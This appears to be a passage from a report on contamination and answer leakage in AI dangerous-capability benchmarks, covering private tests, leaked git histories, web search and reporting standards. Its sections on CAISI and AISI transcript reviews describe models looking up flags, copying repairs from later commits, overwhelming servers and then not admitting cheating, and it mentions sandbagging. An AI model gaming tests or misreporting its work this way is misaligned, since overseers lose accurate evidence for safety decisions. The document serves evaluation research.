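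Related items can be a problem even when no item appears twice. Two audits of tests in which a model answers questions about microscope slides of tumours found this problem in public training data. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) reports that one model's training data covered 92.3% of the cases in a popular test. On a test where only some patients had leaked, the model scored higher on the leaked questions. Removing shared patients was not enough, because slides from the same hospitals remained. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) also found overlap between institutions where removing duplicate cases appeared to have worked. For text-based biology tests, the equivalent would be several questions written from one paper.

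Outside evaluators can run these searches only if the training data are public. For most of the models that raise concerns about biological weapons, evaluators have to rely on the developer's account. A useful account would name the tests, state the matching rule, report the share of test items found in the training data, and give separate scores for items with and without a match.

### Marker strings

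A marker string, often called a canary, is a long random sequence that a benchmark's creators put in every file. Developers can then discard any training document that contains it. Filtering this way takes little effort and doesn't require knowing the questions, but it depends on every developer choosing to do it.

A canary string protects only the files that contain it. If someone copies a question into a forum post without the string, a filter that searches training data for the string will miss the post. The filter also won't remove the papers that experts used to write the questions. For biology tests, it therefore helps prevent models from memorising the questions while keeping the literature in the training data, as a test of knowledge requires.

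Outsiders can also use a marker, a long random string in the test file, to look for leaks. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, its training data almost certainly included it. Failure is weak evidence that the file did not leak, because the model may have been trained on the file without memorising the string, or on a copy from which someone had removed it.

### Private questions

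Keeping questions private protects better against memorised answers. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, asks for practical help with virology experiments. Meta classifies it as private, unlike WMDP.

Its format also limits shortcuts. In the version that Meta and Reflection used, each question has four to ten statements, and the model must select exactly the correct ones. A random selection would be right about 7% of the time with four statements and 0.1% with ten.

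On the 101 questions that need no images, Meta measured 23.8% for Code World Model and 40.7% for gpt-oss-120b, compared with 22.0% for human experts. Reflection used a newer version from July 2026 with 107 such questions. On that version, Beam scored 52%, the best of 13 open-weight models scored 56.4%, and experts scored 21.1%. The two versions may differ in difficulty, so the rise from 40.7% does not precisely measure progress, but it is hard to dismiss scores more than twice as high as those of experts.

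If the questions have stayed private, these models can't have memorised them. They may still have read the answers in papers or laboratory forums, because a new virology question may have an old answer. The score is therefore sound evidence of knowledge, but weaker evidence that a model could solve an experimental problem with no published solution. By contrast, Reflection writes that Irregular's unreleased hacking challenges rule out memorised solutions, because both the challenge and its solution are new.

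Questions become harder to keep private as more developers use them. Anyone who runs the test on their own computers has a copy, which can end up in training data by accident. SecureBio's dated releases help because a model whose training ended before July 2026 can't have seen questions written for that month's version. But the number of text-only questions rose only from 101 to 107, so many may be carried over from the earlier version, and the release date doesn't show when those were written.

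Private questions can also reveal whether a public test has leaked. Li and colleagues found similar scores on WMDP's public biology questions and the 122 they withheld, but both models dated from 2023, before the public questions came out. The result is a clean baseline, but it can't show whether later models have memorised the questions. Repeating the comparison with a current model would be informative if the withheld questions are still secret. With only 122 withheld questions, the comparison would reliably detect only gaps of about 10 points or more. The withheld questions might also differ from the public ones in difficulty, because experts withheld them as too sensitive.

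### Altered questions and protocols

Rewriting a public test takes less work than writing a new one. O'Brien and colleagues hid WMDP's answer options, so a model gains nothing from remembering that the answer was B. Reflection scored the chemistry questions by the probability the model gave each letter from A to D, so a memorised letter would have been enough to answer correctly. Shuffling the options would guard against this with almost no extra work.

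A model that has memorised the wording of the answer can still recognise it without the option letters. Rewording the question doesn't reliably help either. In *CleanScore*, the gain from leaked science questions survived rewording, although in *Test of Time* most of the gap on programming problems disappeared after rewording. A lower score after rewording is a warning sign, but a stable score could mean real knowledge or a well-memorised answer.

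Some biology tests alter the source material. ProtocolQA uses published laboratory protocols with an error introduced into each, and the model must say how to correct it. In BioLP-Bench, the model must find the mistake itself and explain it in its own words. Krishna and colleagues found that Nova Premier scored 48% on ProtocolQA and 23% on BioLP-Bench, compared with 34% and 10% for its predecessor.

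Even if the altered protocol is new, the original is public, so a model that remembers the original can find the error by comparing the two. Whether this counts as contamination again depends on the claim the score is used to support. A model that has memorised a protocol can help someone follow it, but its score may overstate how well it would find a mistake in an unfamiliar one.

### Protocols written for the test

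Developers can avoid published protocols by having experts write new ones. To build the BioProtocol Proxy test, Meta and outside specialists chose 15 low-risk organisms that resemble dangerous ones in relevant ways. The specialists wrote detailed protocols for working with these organisms, then adapted them to other methods and conditions, for a total of 60 protocols. They used these to write 400 multiple-choice questions about missing steps, mistakes and the order of steps.

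Code World Model answered 43.6% of these questions correctly, and the best of the four models, Qwen3-Coder, answered 51.0%. The same four models scored between 78% and 86% on WMDP's biology questions. The new test is harder because it requires more than isolated facts, so that difference should not be attributed to contamination. The order of the models is better evidence, since any advantage that contamination gave one model on WMDP should disappear on a private test. Qwen3-Coder went from third to first, but its lead over gpt-oss-120b was only 0.7 points, with a margin of error of almost 5 points on each score.

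A new protocol may not contain new knowledge, because the experts who write it will draw on methods they have read or used, many of which are in the literature. Meta's description of the test does not mention a search for similar published protocols. Such a search would show which questions a model could answer by recalling a similar protocol and which require it to adapt what it knows.

A trial with people avoids this problem, because a novice gets the same help whether the model memorized a published method or worked it out. Reflection gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to plan how to reconstruct a historical pandemic virus in a laboratory. Ten used Beam and ten used another open-weight model, Kimi K3. An expert scored the plans, but nobody tried them in a laboratory. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, but one Kimi user scored 56 points, about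 85% of the Kimi group's total.

The trial is too small to support Reflection's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help. If a model enabled one novice in ten to write a useful plan, there would be a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that nobody in a group of ten succeeded.

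## Answers the model finds during the test

A temporal split protects only against answers that a model learned in training. Many coding and hacking tests give the model a computer, and some also give it web access, so it may find the answer during the test. Angulo and colleagues call this acquired contamination. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) points out in an account of its own tests that this can affect even an item newer than the model.

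Web access is a particular problem for tests sorted by date. An item's date is usually when text that reveals its answer went online, so the model may be able to look that text up during the test, even for the 15 clean tasks in the 54-task example.

The answer can also be in the test environment, meaning the files and computers that the evaluator gives the model. Such a leak is the evaluator's mistake, and every model tested can find the answer until someone fixes it. Sometimes the answer is in the task description. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found several coding tasks in which the bug report spelled out the repair, including which files to change.

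### What CAISI found in its own logs

In November 2025, CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* reported the results of a search through transcripts of CAISI's past tests. A transcript records everything the model wrote, the commands it ran and the output it got back. There were too many transcripts for people to read, so CAISI used language models as reviewers. Each reviewer received a transcript, a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark and the intended solution, then rated its confidence in each suspected case of cheating from 1 to 10. CAISI kept the cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people then checked the successful ones.

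| Benchmark | What the model looked up | Successful cases | Share of all logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 tasks) | Flags and walkthroughs on the web | GPT-5: 3, o3: 1 | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | A newer version of the code it had to repair | o3: 2 | 0.1% |

The shares come from the overview by Hamin and Edelman, who call them lower bounds. The shares are also averages over all the models, most of which had no such cases. On SWE-bench Verified, each model tried each task once, so o3's two cases are 0.4% of its own runs. The number of attempts on Cybench varied between models, so GPT-5's own rate there can't be calculated from these figures.

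CAISI also found that agents had discovered a Cybench flag that someone had accidentally included in a configuration file. It does not say how many runs were affected. Checking the task's date would not have revealed this leak, because the flag was in the files supplied with the test.

A different kind of shortcut was much more common. In 4.8% of the logs from CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, models succeeded by overwhelming the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. This inflates the score just as contamination does, although it is not contamination because the models learned nothing about the answer.

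CAISI's instructions for Cybench did not forbid the models to look up flags or walkthroughs. CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* argues that this does not affect whether the score is valid. If the evaluator wanted to measure hacking and the model searched for the flag, the test measured the wrong thing.

### Later commits in SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified asks a model to repair real bugs in open-source projects. The model gets the project's code as it stood before the repair, and automated tests check the result. Users discovered that the project histories supplied with the tasks contained later commits, including the repairs, which a model could find with ordinary commands for searching the history.

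In CAISI's logs, Claude Opus 4 sometimes viewed later commits, but never the official repair for its assigned bug. *Automated Transcript Analysis* found models that read the human-written repair and copied it. Members of the SWE-bench team wrote on the forum Hacker News that their code for hiding later commits had not worked, that they had fixed it, and that the failure had affected only a "tiny fraction" of runs. Another user objected that the team had described its own check as quick and preliminary.

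A model that finds a later fix during the test benefits from time-travel leakage in nearly its original form. In Tan and colleagues' example of ten changes, C7 repairs C5, and a cross-validated defect predictor can train on C7 before predicting whether the earlier change C6 is defective. A model in SWE-bench that had to fix C5 at the time of C6 could likewise open C7 and read the repair.

The leak is more severe for the language model because it gets the complete repair, while the defect predictor gets only a statistical hint. But the language model gets the repair only if it looks for it, whereas the defect predictor always trains on the later changes. The same faulty test can therefore inflate one model's score without changing another's.

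Leakage during the test is easier to fix than contamination in training, because the evaluator controls the project history and can cut it at the task's starting point. This does not require reliable dates, since each Git commit identifies the commits it builds on. The evaluator can keep the starting commit and everything it builds on, and delete the rest.

### How much the later commits raised scores

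Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues measured the effect on SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark with 731 public tasks, in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026). They tested each model with the original project histories and again with the later commits removed. The code files were identical in both conditions, and the models had no internet access. Evaluators can almost never run such a controlled experiment on training data.

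| Model | Original histories | Later commits removed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8% | 43.4% | 14.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 50.0% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.6% | 53.7% | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% | −0.5 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so a drop of less than about 2.3 points could easily be due to chance. Of the 13 models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, only Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost more than that. Gupta and colleagues report 6.9 points as the largest inflation, but their separate results for open-weight models include the much larger drop for Qwen3-Coder Next. Without the later commits, Qwen3-Coder Next's score is close to the 44.3% its developer published.

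The leak also changed which model scored higher. Opus 4.6 scored 2.9 points above the older Opus 4.5 with the original histories, but 3.1 points below it without the later commits.

Gupta and colleagues also counted the tasks that a model solved after opening the exact commit that contained the repair. For GPT-5.4 these made up 5.3% of all tasks, more than its drop of 3.3 points, probably because it could have solved some of them anyway. For Opus 4.6 they made up 4.7%, less than its drop of 6.9 points. The count leaves out tasks where the model learned the answer another way, such as from a neighbouring commit that contains the same edit.

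A model's instructions can greatly increase the effect of the leak. Qwen3.6 27B scored 51.4% with the original histories and 49.7% without the later commits, a difference that could be chance. When Gupta and colleagues told it to consult the history before editing any file, it scored 66.8% with the original histories. The 49.7% score came from a run without that instruction, so part of the rise may come from legitimate use of older commits. Still, an evaluator who finds no effect with one set of instructions can't assume that the leak is harmless with another.

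SWE-bench-Multilingual had the same fault as SWE-bench Pro. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, found later commits in some of the SWE-bench-Multilingual environments and removed the commits before running their own tests.

### When the answer is in the earlier history

Cutting off later commits is not enough when earlier ones contain the answer. The Commit0 benchmark removes code from a project and tests whether the model can write it again, but the earlier history still contained the original code. *Hodoscope* (2026) reports that MiniMax-M2.5 found that code and copied it. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models fell by about 12.5 points each. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, so there were probably only 16 tasks. That would mean MiniMax-M2.5 solved five fewer tasks and the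 other models each solved two fewer.

It is harder to say whether an earlier repair of a similar bug counts as a leak. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a model that searched the project's history for an earlier fix, found one that made the change it needed, and followed it almost line by line. A programmer maintaining the project could have done the same. The solution is fair if the test measures how well a model maintains real projects, but it is weak evidence that the model could repair an unfamiliar flaw.

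The environment in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* contains only the faulty version of the code, without its history. *SWE-Time* (2026) needs some history because one of its tasks is to find the earlier change that caused a bug, so it cuts the history at a date chosen for each case and keeps what came before.

### Answers found by searching the web

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three of Perplexity's search agents on public question sets. It counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. This happened for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1.0% to 1.2% in SimpleQA and 1.9% to 4.2% in GPQA.

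When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the contaminated questions dropped by about 15%. CAISI repeats this figure without saying that it applies only to those questions. If it means 15 percentage points, the effect on the whole of Humanity's Last Exam would be only about half a point (0.034 × 15). The true effect may be larger, since the researchers looked for copies on only one site and identified them by their web addresses. However, search agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved pages from Hugging Face.

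Han and colleagues also tried, in effect, a temporal split of the web by limiting searches to pages from before each benchmark's release. On Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, scores were lower than with unrestricted search but well above those without search. Newer pages therefore probably helped, whether through copies of the questions or legitimate information. However, the filter relied on dates in the pages' metadata and could let through pages that lacked them.

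Older tests tend to have more copies online. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a search agent on six sets of medical and biological questions. The agent retrieved the answers to about 1% of the questions in MedXpertQA but about 24% of those in MedMCQA, an older set that exam-preparation sites and forums have widely copied. A test can therefore become more contaminated for a model long after the model's training ends.

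### Restricting the network

An evaluator has to deal with both the project history and the web. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the coding-model developer Poolside, reports that after the company cleaned up the local history, its agents looked for the fix on GitHub. Cursor, a coding tool company, now removes the history and blocks all network access except to sites that distribute software packages.

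An exception for package downloads can also leak answers. In CAISI's logs, o3 sometimes installed the latest version of the library it was supposed to repair and read the corrected code. An evaluator could prevent this by allowing only package versions released before the repair.

Cutting off the web completely in cyber tests also stops models from using it to read documentation and install tools. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the center now runs its coding tests offline but allows package installation and a list of approved sites in its cyber tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has allowed full internet access in some cyber tests because a capable human attacker would have it.

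Web access makes a test more realistic when the model finds something a real attacker could also use, such as a published exploit. But a model that copies the flag from a contest write-up hasn't shown any ability that would help in a real attack, because no such write-up exists for a real target. An evaluator who has the resources should run the test both with and without web access and report the two scores separately.

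Isolation can also fail, as in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face that *When Benchmarks Become Adversarial* (2026) recounts.

### Certifying each run

A model may find the answer in one run and not in the next, so the evaluator has to check each run as well as certify that the benchmark is clean. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model it checked for cheating in its cyber tests tried to cheat at least some of the time. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026). This rate can't be compared with CAISI's 0.3% for Cybench, because AISI counted failed attempts as well as successful ones and defined cheating more broadly, to include attacks on systems outside the task.

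Evaluators can't rely on the model to report what it did. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, they described them as wrong less than half the time, and they often didn't mention them in their written reasoning. AISI therefore manually reviews the transcripts for all the capability results it publishes. It knows of no published result that undetected cheating inflated, but it acknowledges that its methods may work less well on more capable models.

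A useful record of a run would state the model's version, tools and network access, which history and files the evaluator had removed, and what the transcript review found. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) does part of this by labelling individual successes as unearned. In one of these, on SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 found the commit with the repair and opened it.

Evaluators handle such runs in different ways. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) counts a success as a failure if the transcript contains a forbidden command for viewing the history. CAISI suggests discarding affected runs if there are few, and automatically counting them as failures if there are many.

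Suppose a model solves 9 of the 15 clean tasks in the 54-task example, and the review shows that it read write-ups for two of the nine. Its score is 60% (9/15) if the evaluator ignores this, 54% (7/13) if they discard the two runs, and 47% (7/15) if they count them as failures. Counting them as failures is a reasonable penalty on a public leaderboard, but in a test for danger it could make the model look less capable than it is, because the model might have solved both tasks without help. A better option is to rerun both tasks with the write-ups out of reach or, if that is impossible, to report the range from 47% to 60%.

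## Using a possibly contaminated score to judge danger

After dating the tasks, comparing the groups and reviewing the transcripts, an evaluator still has to decide whether the model needs safeguards. That decision depends less on the exact amount of contamination than on whether contamination could have moved the score across the threshold.

The purpose of the test also matters. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of governments, advises evaluators to settle the purpose first, because it affects every later choice. Two possible purposes it gives are comparing models and assessing the risk of misuse. In a comparison, a memorised answer gives a model an unfair advantage over models that never saw it, so the evaluator should try to remove that advantage. In a test for misuse,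 the evaluator wants to know what an attacker could get from the model, and a memorised answer may be what the attacker needs.

### False alarms and false reassurance

In a false alarm, a model scores above the threshold although its capability is below it, and the developer delays or restricts a useful model, perhaps one that defenders could have used to repair their software. False reassurance is the opposite error, which leads the developer to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, that the decision to release an open-weight model is often irreversible because nobody can recall the copies.

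Contamination usually raises scores, so it mostly causes false alarms. But it can also cause false reassurance when a model's safety is judged against another model's score. Under the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a developer may skip independent outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe" to an accepted reference model. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks. A more capable model could meet this condition if the reference model had memorised more of the answers. The code requires a safety margin for uncertainty, and differences in contamination are a good reason to make it wide.

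Discounting a possibly contaminated score too much can also cause false reassurance. A model with a perfect score on an old hacking test may have been trained on write-ups of every task and still be excellent at hacking.

How sure an evaluator should be depends on the costs of the two errors. Let *p* be the probability that the model is above the threshold, *R* the cost of false reassurance and *A* the cost of a false alarm. Adding safeguards has the lower expected cost when *pR* > (1 − *p*)*A*, which means

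*p* > *A*/(*A* + *R*).

If false reassurance is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, safeguards are worth adding once *p* exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but an evaluator who waits for 95% confidence before acting implicitly treats a false alarm as 19 times as harmful as false reassurance.

### The public score as an upper bound

If leaked answers can only raise a model's score, a model that fails a contaminated public test would also fail without the contamination. The evaluator can therefore use the public score without needing dates, private tasks or access to the training data. Suppose the threshold is 50% and a model solves 8 of 40 old public tasks. The 95% interval runs from about 10% to 35%, so the model is below the threshold however many of its eight successes came from memory.

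Reflection relies on this logic in its report on Beam, which it tested on 50 hacking challenges from Irregular. It calls strong performance "necessary but not sufficient evidence" that a model would help real attackers. If strong performance is necessary, a weak score is evidence that the model wouldn't help them. But "necessary" is probably too strong, because a model that fails at hacking puzzles could still write convincing phishing emails.

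McCaslin and colleagues give a clearer version in a fictional example of good reporting. The developer registers in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test would be strong evidence against expert-level skill at fixing laboratory problems. The test is easier than the real work, and people with an undergraduate science degree score 60%. A score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence of that skill and would lead to further tests. Under this rule, contamination can trigger unnecessary tests, but it can't make a dangerous model look safe.

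OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports scores on 108 ProtocolQA questions that OpenAI made open-ended. The models may well have been trained on the published protocols behind these questions, yet every model scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with PhDs. Contamination is unlikely to explain low scores, so the result is reasonable evidence that the models were worse than experts at this task.

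The upper bound holds only if the leaked answers didn't lower the score. They usually don't, but in one *CleanScore* experiment, fine-tuning a model on leaked questions lowered its score on them by 18 points. The threshold must also be a fixed score, not a comparison with another model. And evaluators must have tested the model at full effort, which is the condition they most often fail to meet.

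### Why a low score requires full effort

Elicitation means getting a model to show everything it can do. An evaluator can give the model better tools and instructions, more time and more attempts, or fine-tune it for the task. A low score after weak elicitation may reflect the evaluator's setup more than the model's ability.

Suppose a model could solve 60% of a set of tasks with good tools and no leaked answers. Poor tools and refusals lower its score by 30 points, and memorised solutions raise it by 10. It scores 40%, so it appears to be below a 50% threshold when it is really above it. The contaminated score is an upper bound on the model's capability only if contamination added at least as many points as weak elicitation removed, and the evaluator usually doesn't know either amount.

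*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), from Palisade Research, reports that many earlier studies found low performance and that follow-up work got much better performance from the models. As a remedy, it proposes letting several teams compete to get the best performance from a model, so that the result depends less on one team's skill.

Meta concluded that Code World Model poses a "moderate" cyber risk because its scores were comparable to or below those of other open models. Meta also acknowledged that its setup may have underestimated what the model could do with better supporting software, and that a fuller test would include malicious fine-tuning. These limitations weaken the conclusion considerably, because an attacker with the model's weights can add better software and fine-tune the model.

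OpenAI made a more serious attempt with the version of gpt-oss that Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned. It also trained that version to comply with harmful requests and tested it at its highest reasoning setting. Outside experts reviewed the methods and made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. The changes included fine-tuning data on repairing laboratory protocols and a new, uncontaminated test of that skill. OpenAI's finding that the model was below its "High" threshold therefore doesn't depend only on public questions.

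McCaslin and colleagues note that versions of a model with safeguards sometimes score higher than those without, perhaps because the training that removes refusals damages other abilities, so an evaluator should test both. The EU code also requires developers to minimise the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly, and to match the elicitation skill of the attackers they are worried about.

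Evaluators can look for a model's best performance without running hundreds of repetitions. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that large samples are needed only to measure average performance. A few successful attempts can show that a model is able to do a task, and a person may step in when an obstacle unrelated to the model's ability, such as a login check or a broken server, stops it. But a few failures don't rule out the ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says performance depends so heavily on the examples and instructions that it is hard to prove with high confidence that a system can't do a dangerous task.

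### When only unseen tasks will do

A high score on public tasks, by contrast, may overstate what a model can do against a new target, because the model may have recalled solutions that don't exist for that target. Irregular makes this point about hacking tests, where success on a known flaw can reflect a mix of reasoning, adaptation, exploit writing and recall. If the danger is that a model will find flaws before defenders do, only tasks with no published solution test for it directly.

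Anthropic gives the same reason for entering Claude in live hacking competitions. The challenges are new to everyone, so the company can be sure the model did not see the answers in training. It had entered Claude in seven competitions at the time of writing.

This view is right when the claim is about new problems. To support such a claim with a high score, the evaluator needs a clean subset, and the confidence interval for the model's score on that subset should lie entirely above the threshold. If the threshold is 50% and there are 15 clean tasks, the model has to solve at least 12, which gives an interval of about 55% to 93%. If it solved 11, the interval would include 50%, even if the model had solved every old task.

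An evaluator who accepts only unseen tasks may overlook the danger of a model that is poor at finding new flaws but good at exploiting old ones. Unseen tasks are also scarce, so scores on them tend to be imprecise, and a developer could mistake an uncertain result for a reassuring one.

An unseen task may also fail to measure real-world ability. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* points out that developers can optimise a model for any task precise enough to be a benchmark, and that training environments increasingly resemble benchmarks. A model may therefore do better on new tasks in a familiar format than against real systems.

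### When memorised knowledge is the hazard

A working exploit is equally useful to an attacker whether the model invented it or remembered it. An evaluator who removes every memorised solution from the score may therefore greatly understate what the model can give an attacker. The same is true of dangerous facts in biology.

Some of the precautions developers take make sense only if knowledge from training can add to the danger. Reflection excludes collections of exploits, malware source code and attackers' operational methods from its training data. OpenAI filtered some harmful chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear data out of gpt-oss's pretraining, and its long-form biology questions test whether a model can supply sensitive information for each of five stages in creating a biological threat. The filtering experiment in *Deep Ignorance* has the same premise. However, neither Reflection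 nor OpenAI writes that memorised benchmark answers should stay in the score.

A contaminated score can still indicate danger if the model has memorised something that works outside the test. A memorised exploit can work against every unpatched copy of the program, and a memorised protocol can work in many laboratories, but a memorised flag or option letter is useless anywhere else. An evaluator can check an exploit by moving the same flaw to a differently configured system. If the model can still exploit the flaw, what it memorised is useful to an attacker.

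Memorised material is also usually public, so an attacker could have found it without the model. The Frontier Model Forum recommends asking whether a model helps significantly more than other available resources. An expert who can already search for exploits may gain little from a model that reproduces a memorised one, while a novice may gain a lot if the model also explains, adapts and runs it. A benchmark score can't show how much either would gain, which is a reason to also run trials with people.

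The Forum also lists its members' cyber thresholds as of January 2026. The wording of these thresholds affects how much a remembered exploit should count. The table's last column is an inference from that wording.

| Company | What the model must be able to do | Does a remembered public exploit count? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person discover new, high-value flaws and automate their exploitation | No, because exploiting a known flaw isn't discovering one |
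| Meta (Cyber 1) | Break into a well-protected corporate network without human help, for example one with all patches installed | Very little, because the network has patched the flaws behind published exploits |
| OpenAI (High) | Remove bottlenecks by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Sometimes, because a reasonably hardened target may still have an old flaw |
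| Microsoft (Medium) | Help a low-skilled person with basic phishing, spoofing or social engineering by partly automating some tasks | Yes, if it helps with one of those tasks |

The same benchmark score can therefore need a contamination correction for Amazon's threshold but not for Microsoft's. Evaluators should decide whether each threshold requires the correction before they see the score. Otherwise, a developer could call a success "memorised" after learning that it was inconvenient.

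### What web search adds

Many tests cut off the internet to stop models from looking up answers, but users of the released model may have web search. A model that can't reproduce an exploit from memory in an offline test may find it online. A low offline score is therefore poor evidence about the danger of a deployed model with search, at least when the threat involves known flaws or published methods.

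Under the EU code, developers must test a model the way they expect it to be used, including with the same access to tools. Taken literally, this means testing with search if users will have it. OpenAI allowed search in several of its biology tests. It blocked a list of websites, used a classifier to flag possible cheating, and reviewed the flagged transcripts by hand.

The block list should cover the benchmark's own answers but leave advisories, manuals and papers within reach, since a real attacker has those too.

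### A threshold of 50% for the 54-task benchmark

Suppose the developer in the 54-task example requires stronger safeguards for any model that can solve at least half of such tasks without having seen their solutions. The evaluator was able to place 40 of the tasks clearly before the cutoff or after the margin, and the model solved 21 of those 40.

| Tasks | Solved | Success rate | 95% interval |
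|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 15 of 25 | 60% | 41% to 77% |
| Clean | 6 of 15 | 40% | 20% to 64% |
| Both groups | 21 of 40 | 52.5% | 37% to 67% |

The combined score of 52.5% is just above the 50% threshold, but memorised solutions could easily explain that. If the model had solved two fewer old tasks, it would have scored 47.5%. Treating the score as an upper bound on the model's ability isn't reassuring either, because the score is above the threshold.

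The clean score of 40% has an interval of 20% to 64%, which includes the threshold, so it can't show whether the model is safe. The model would have had to solve at most three of the 15 clean tasks to be clearly below the threshold. Any result from four to eleven is inconclusive.

If every success rate seemed equally likely before testing, six successes in 15 tasks would leave about a 23% chance that the true rate is above 50%. By the cost formula, safeguards are then worth adding if false reassurance is more than about 3.4 times as bad as a false alarm. That seems a modest assumption for a model that might enable serious cyberattacks. The chance is higher than 23% if the evaluator did not test the model at full effort.

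The evaluator should report that the test did not settle the question, and then do the following.

1. Recommend the stronger safeguards provisionally. If the developer plans to release the weights, it should wait, because it can't add safeguards to copies that other people already have.
2. Check the failures on the clean tasks for refusals, broken tools and time limits. Fix those problems and rerun all 15 tasks at an effort level fixed in advance. If the model solves 12 or more, it is above the threshold and the evaluator can stop.
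3. Get more clean tasks. If the true rate is 40%, the evaluator needs about 190 (2.8² × 0.4 × 0.6/0.1²) for an 80% chance of placing the model below 50%. At the 16 new flaws a month that CyberGym collected, that would take about a year, so it is probably better to commission private tasks or enter the model in live competitions. Adding the 12 undated tasks instead could let contaminated ones back in.
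4. Use other kinds of evidence, such as attacks on realistic networks, probing by security experts, and trials that measure how much the model helps people.

The fourth step would make sense even with a clearer score. The Frontier Model Forum writes that a single evaluation is unlikely to show unequivocally whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold, and recommends basing the decision on the cumulative evidence. It adds that nobody yet knows exactly which combination of evidence is enough.

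### What a report has to state

STREAM is the most detailed standard for this kind of report. McCaslin and colleagues revised it after comments from 23 outside experts. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, the construction and scoring of the test, elicitation, the model's performance, the comparison with people or other models, and the interpretation. A reader gives a report one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. The current version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, but McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity.

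Several of STREAM's criteria are directly relevant to contaminated scores. A report should give the number of tasks and explain how the evaluator chose any subset. It should also state which scores would rule a capability in or out, and whether the evaluator set those ranges before running the test. But STREAM's summary checklist doesn't mention contamination, so a report could satisfy every entry without revealing that all the tasks were older than the model. STREAM also grades only the reporting, so a flawed test can get full marks if the report describes it fully.

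To fill this gap, Angulo and colleagues propose attaching a short record to each score rather than to the benchmark. It has four fields: the groups of items scored separately, the elicitation budget, the contamination controls, and whether the evaluator regenerated the items. An evaluator may enter "unknown", which is better than omitting a field because it shows the reader that the answer is missing. The elicitation budget merits its own field because only 13% of the documents in Angulo and colleagues' audit reported one.

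*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting "no contamination detected" as a result limited by the detection method and the evaluator's access, not as proof that the training data is clean. It also recommends recording the time between the benchmark's release and the model's training cutoff.

Together, these proposals and the checks in the 54-task example suggest the following minimum.

| What to state | Entry for the 54-task example | Basis |
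|---|---|---|
| The claim, the threshold and when it was set | The model can solve such tasks without having seen solutions; 50%, set before the test | STREAM |
| Number of tasks in each group | 25 before the cutoff, 2 inside the margin, 15 clean, 12 undated | STREAM for the counts, Angulo and colleagues for the groups |
| Cutoff, margin and evidence for each date | End of January 2026, three months, and a list of sources for the dates | The dating checks |
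| Separate scores with intervals | 60% (41% to 77%) before the cutoff; 40% (20% to 64%) clean | STREAM for the intervals |
| Effort | Model version, safeguards, tools, attempts, time limits and any fine-tuning | STREAM and the EU code |
| Access to answers during the test | Network rules, deleted files and findings from the transcripts | Mostly the checks on each run |
| Search for leaks in the training data | Method and result, or "unknown" | Angulo and colleagues, *EvalSafetyGap* |
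| Results that would change the conclusion | At least 12 or at most 3 successes on the 15 clean tasks | STREAM |

The EU code could help evaluators replace some of the "unknown" entries. Under the code, evaluation teams are to receive relevant training data and test sets "as appropriate", as well as enough time, with at least 20 business days considered suitable in most cases. With that access, a team could search the training data for test items instead of inferring leaks from dates. The evaluations must also be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible, and an undisclosed leak undermines all three.

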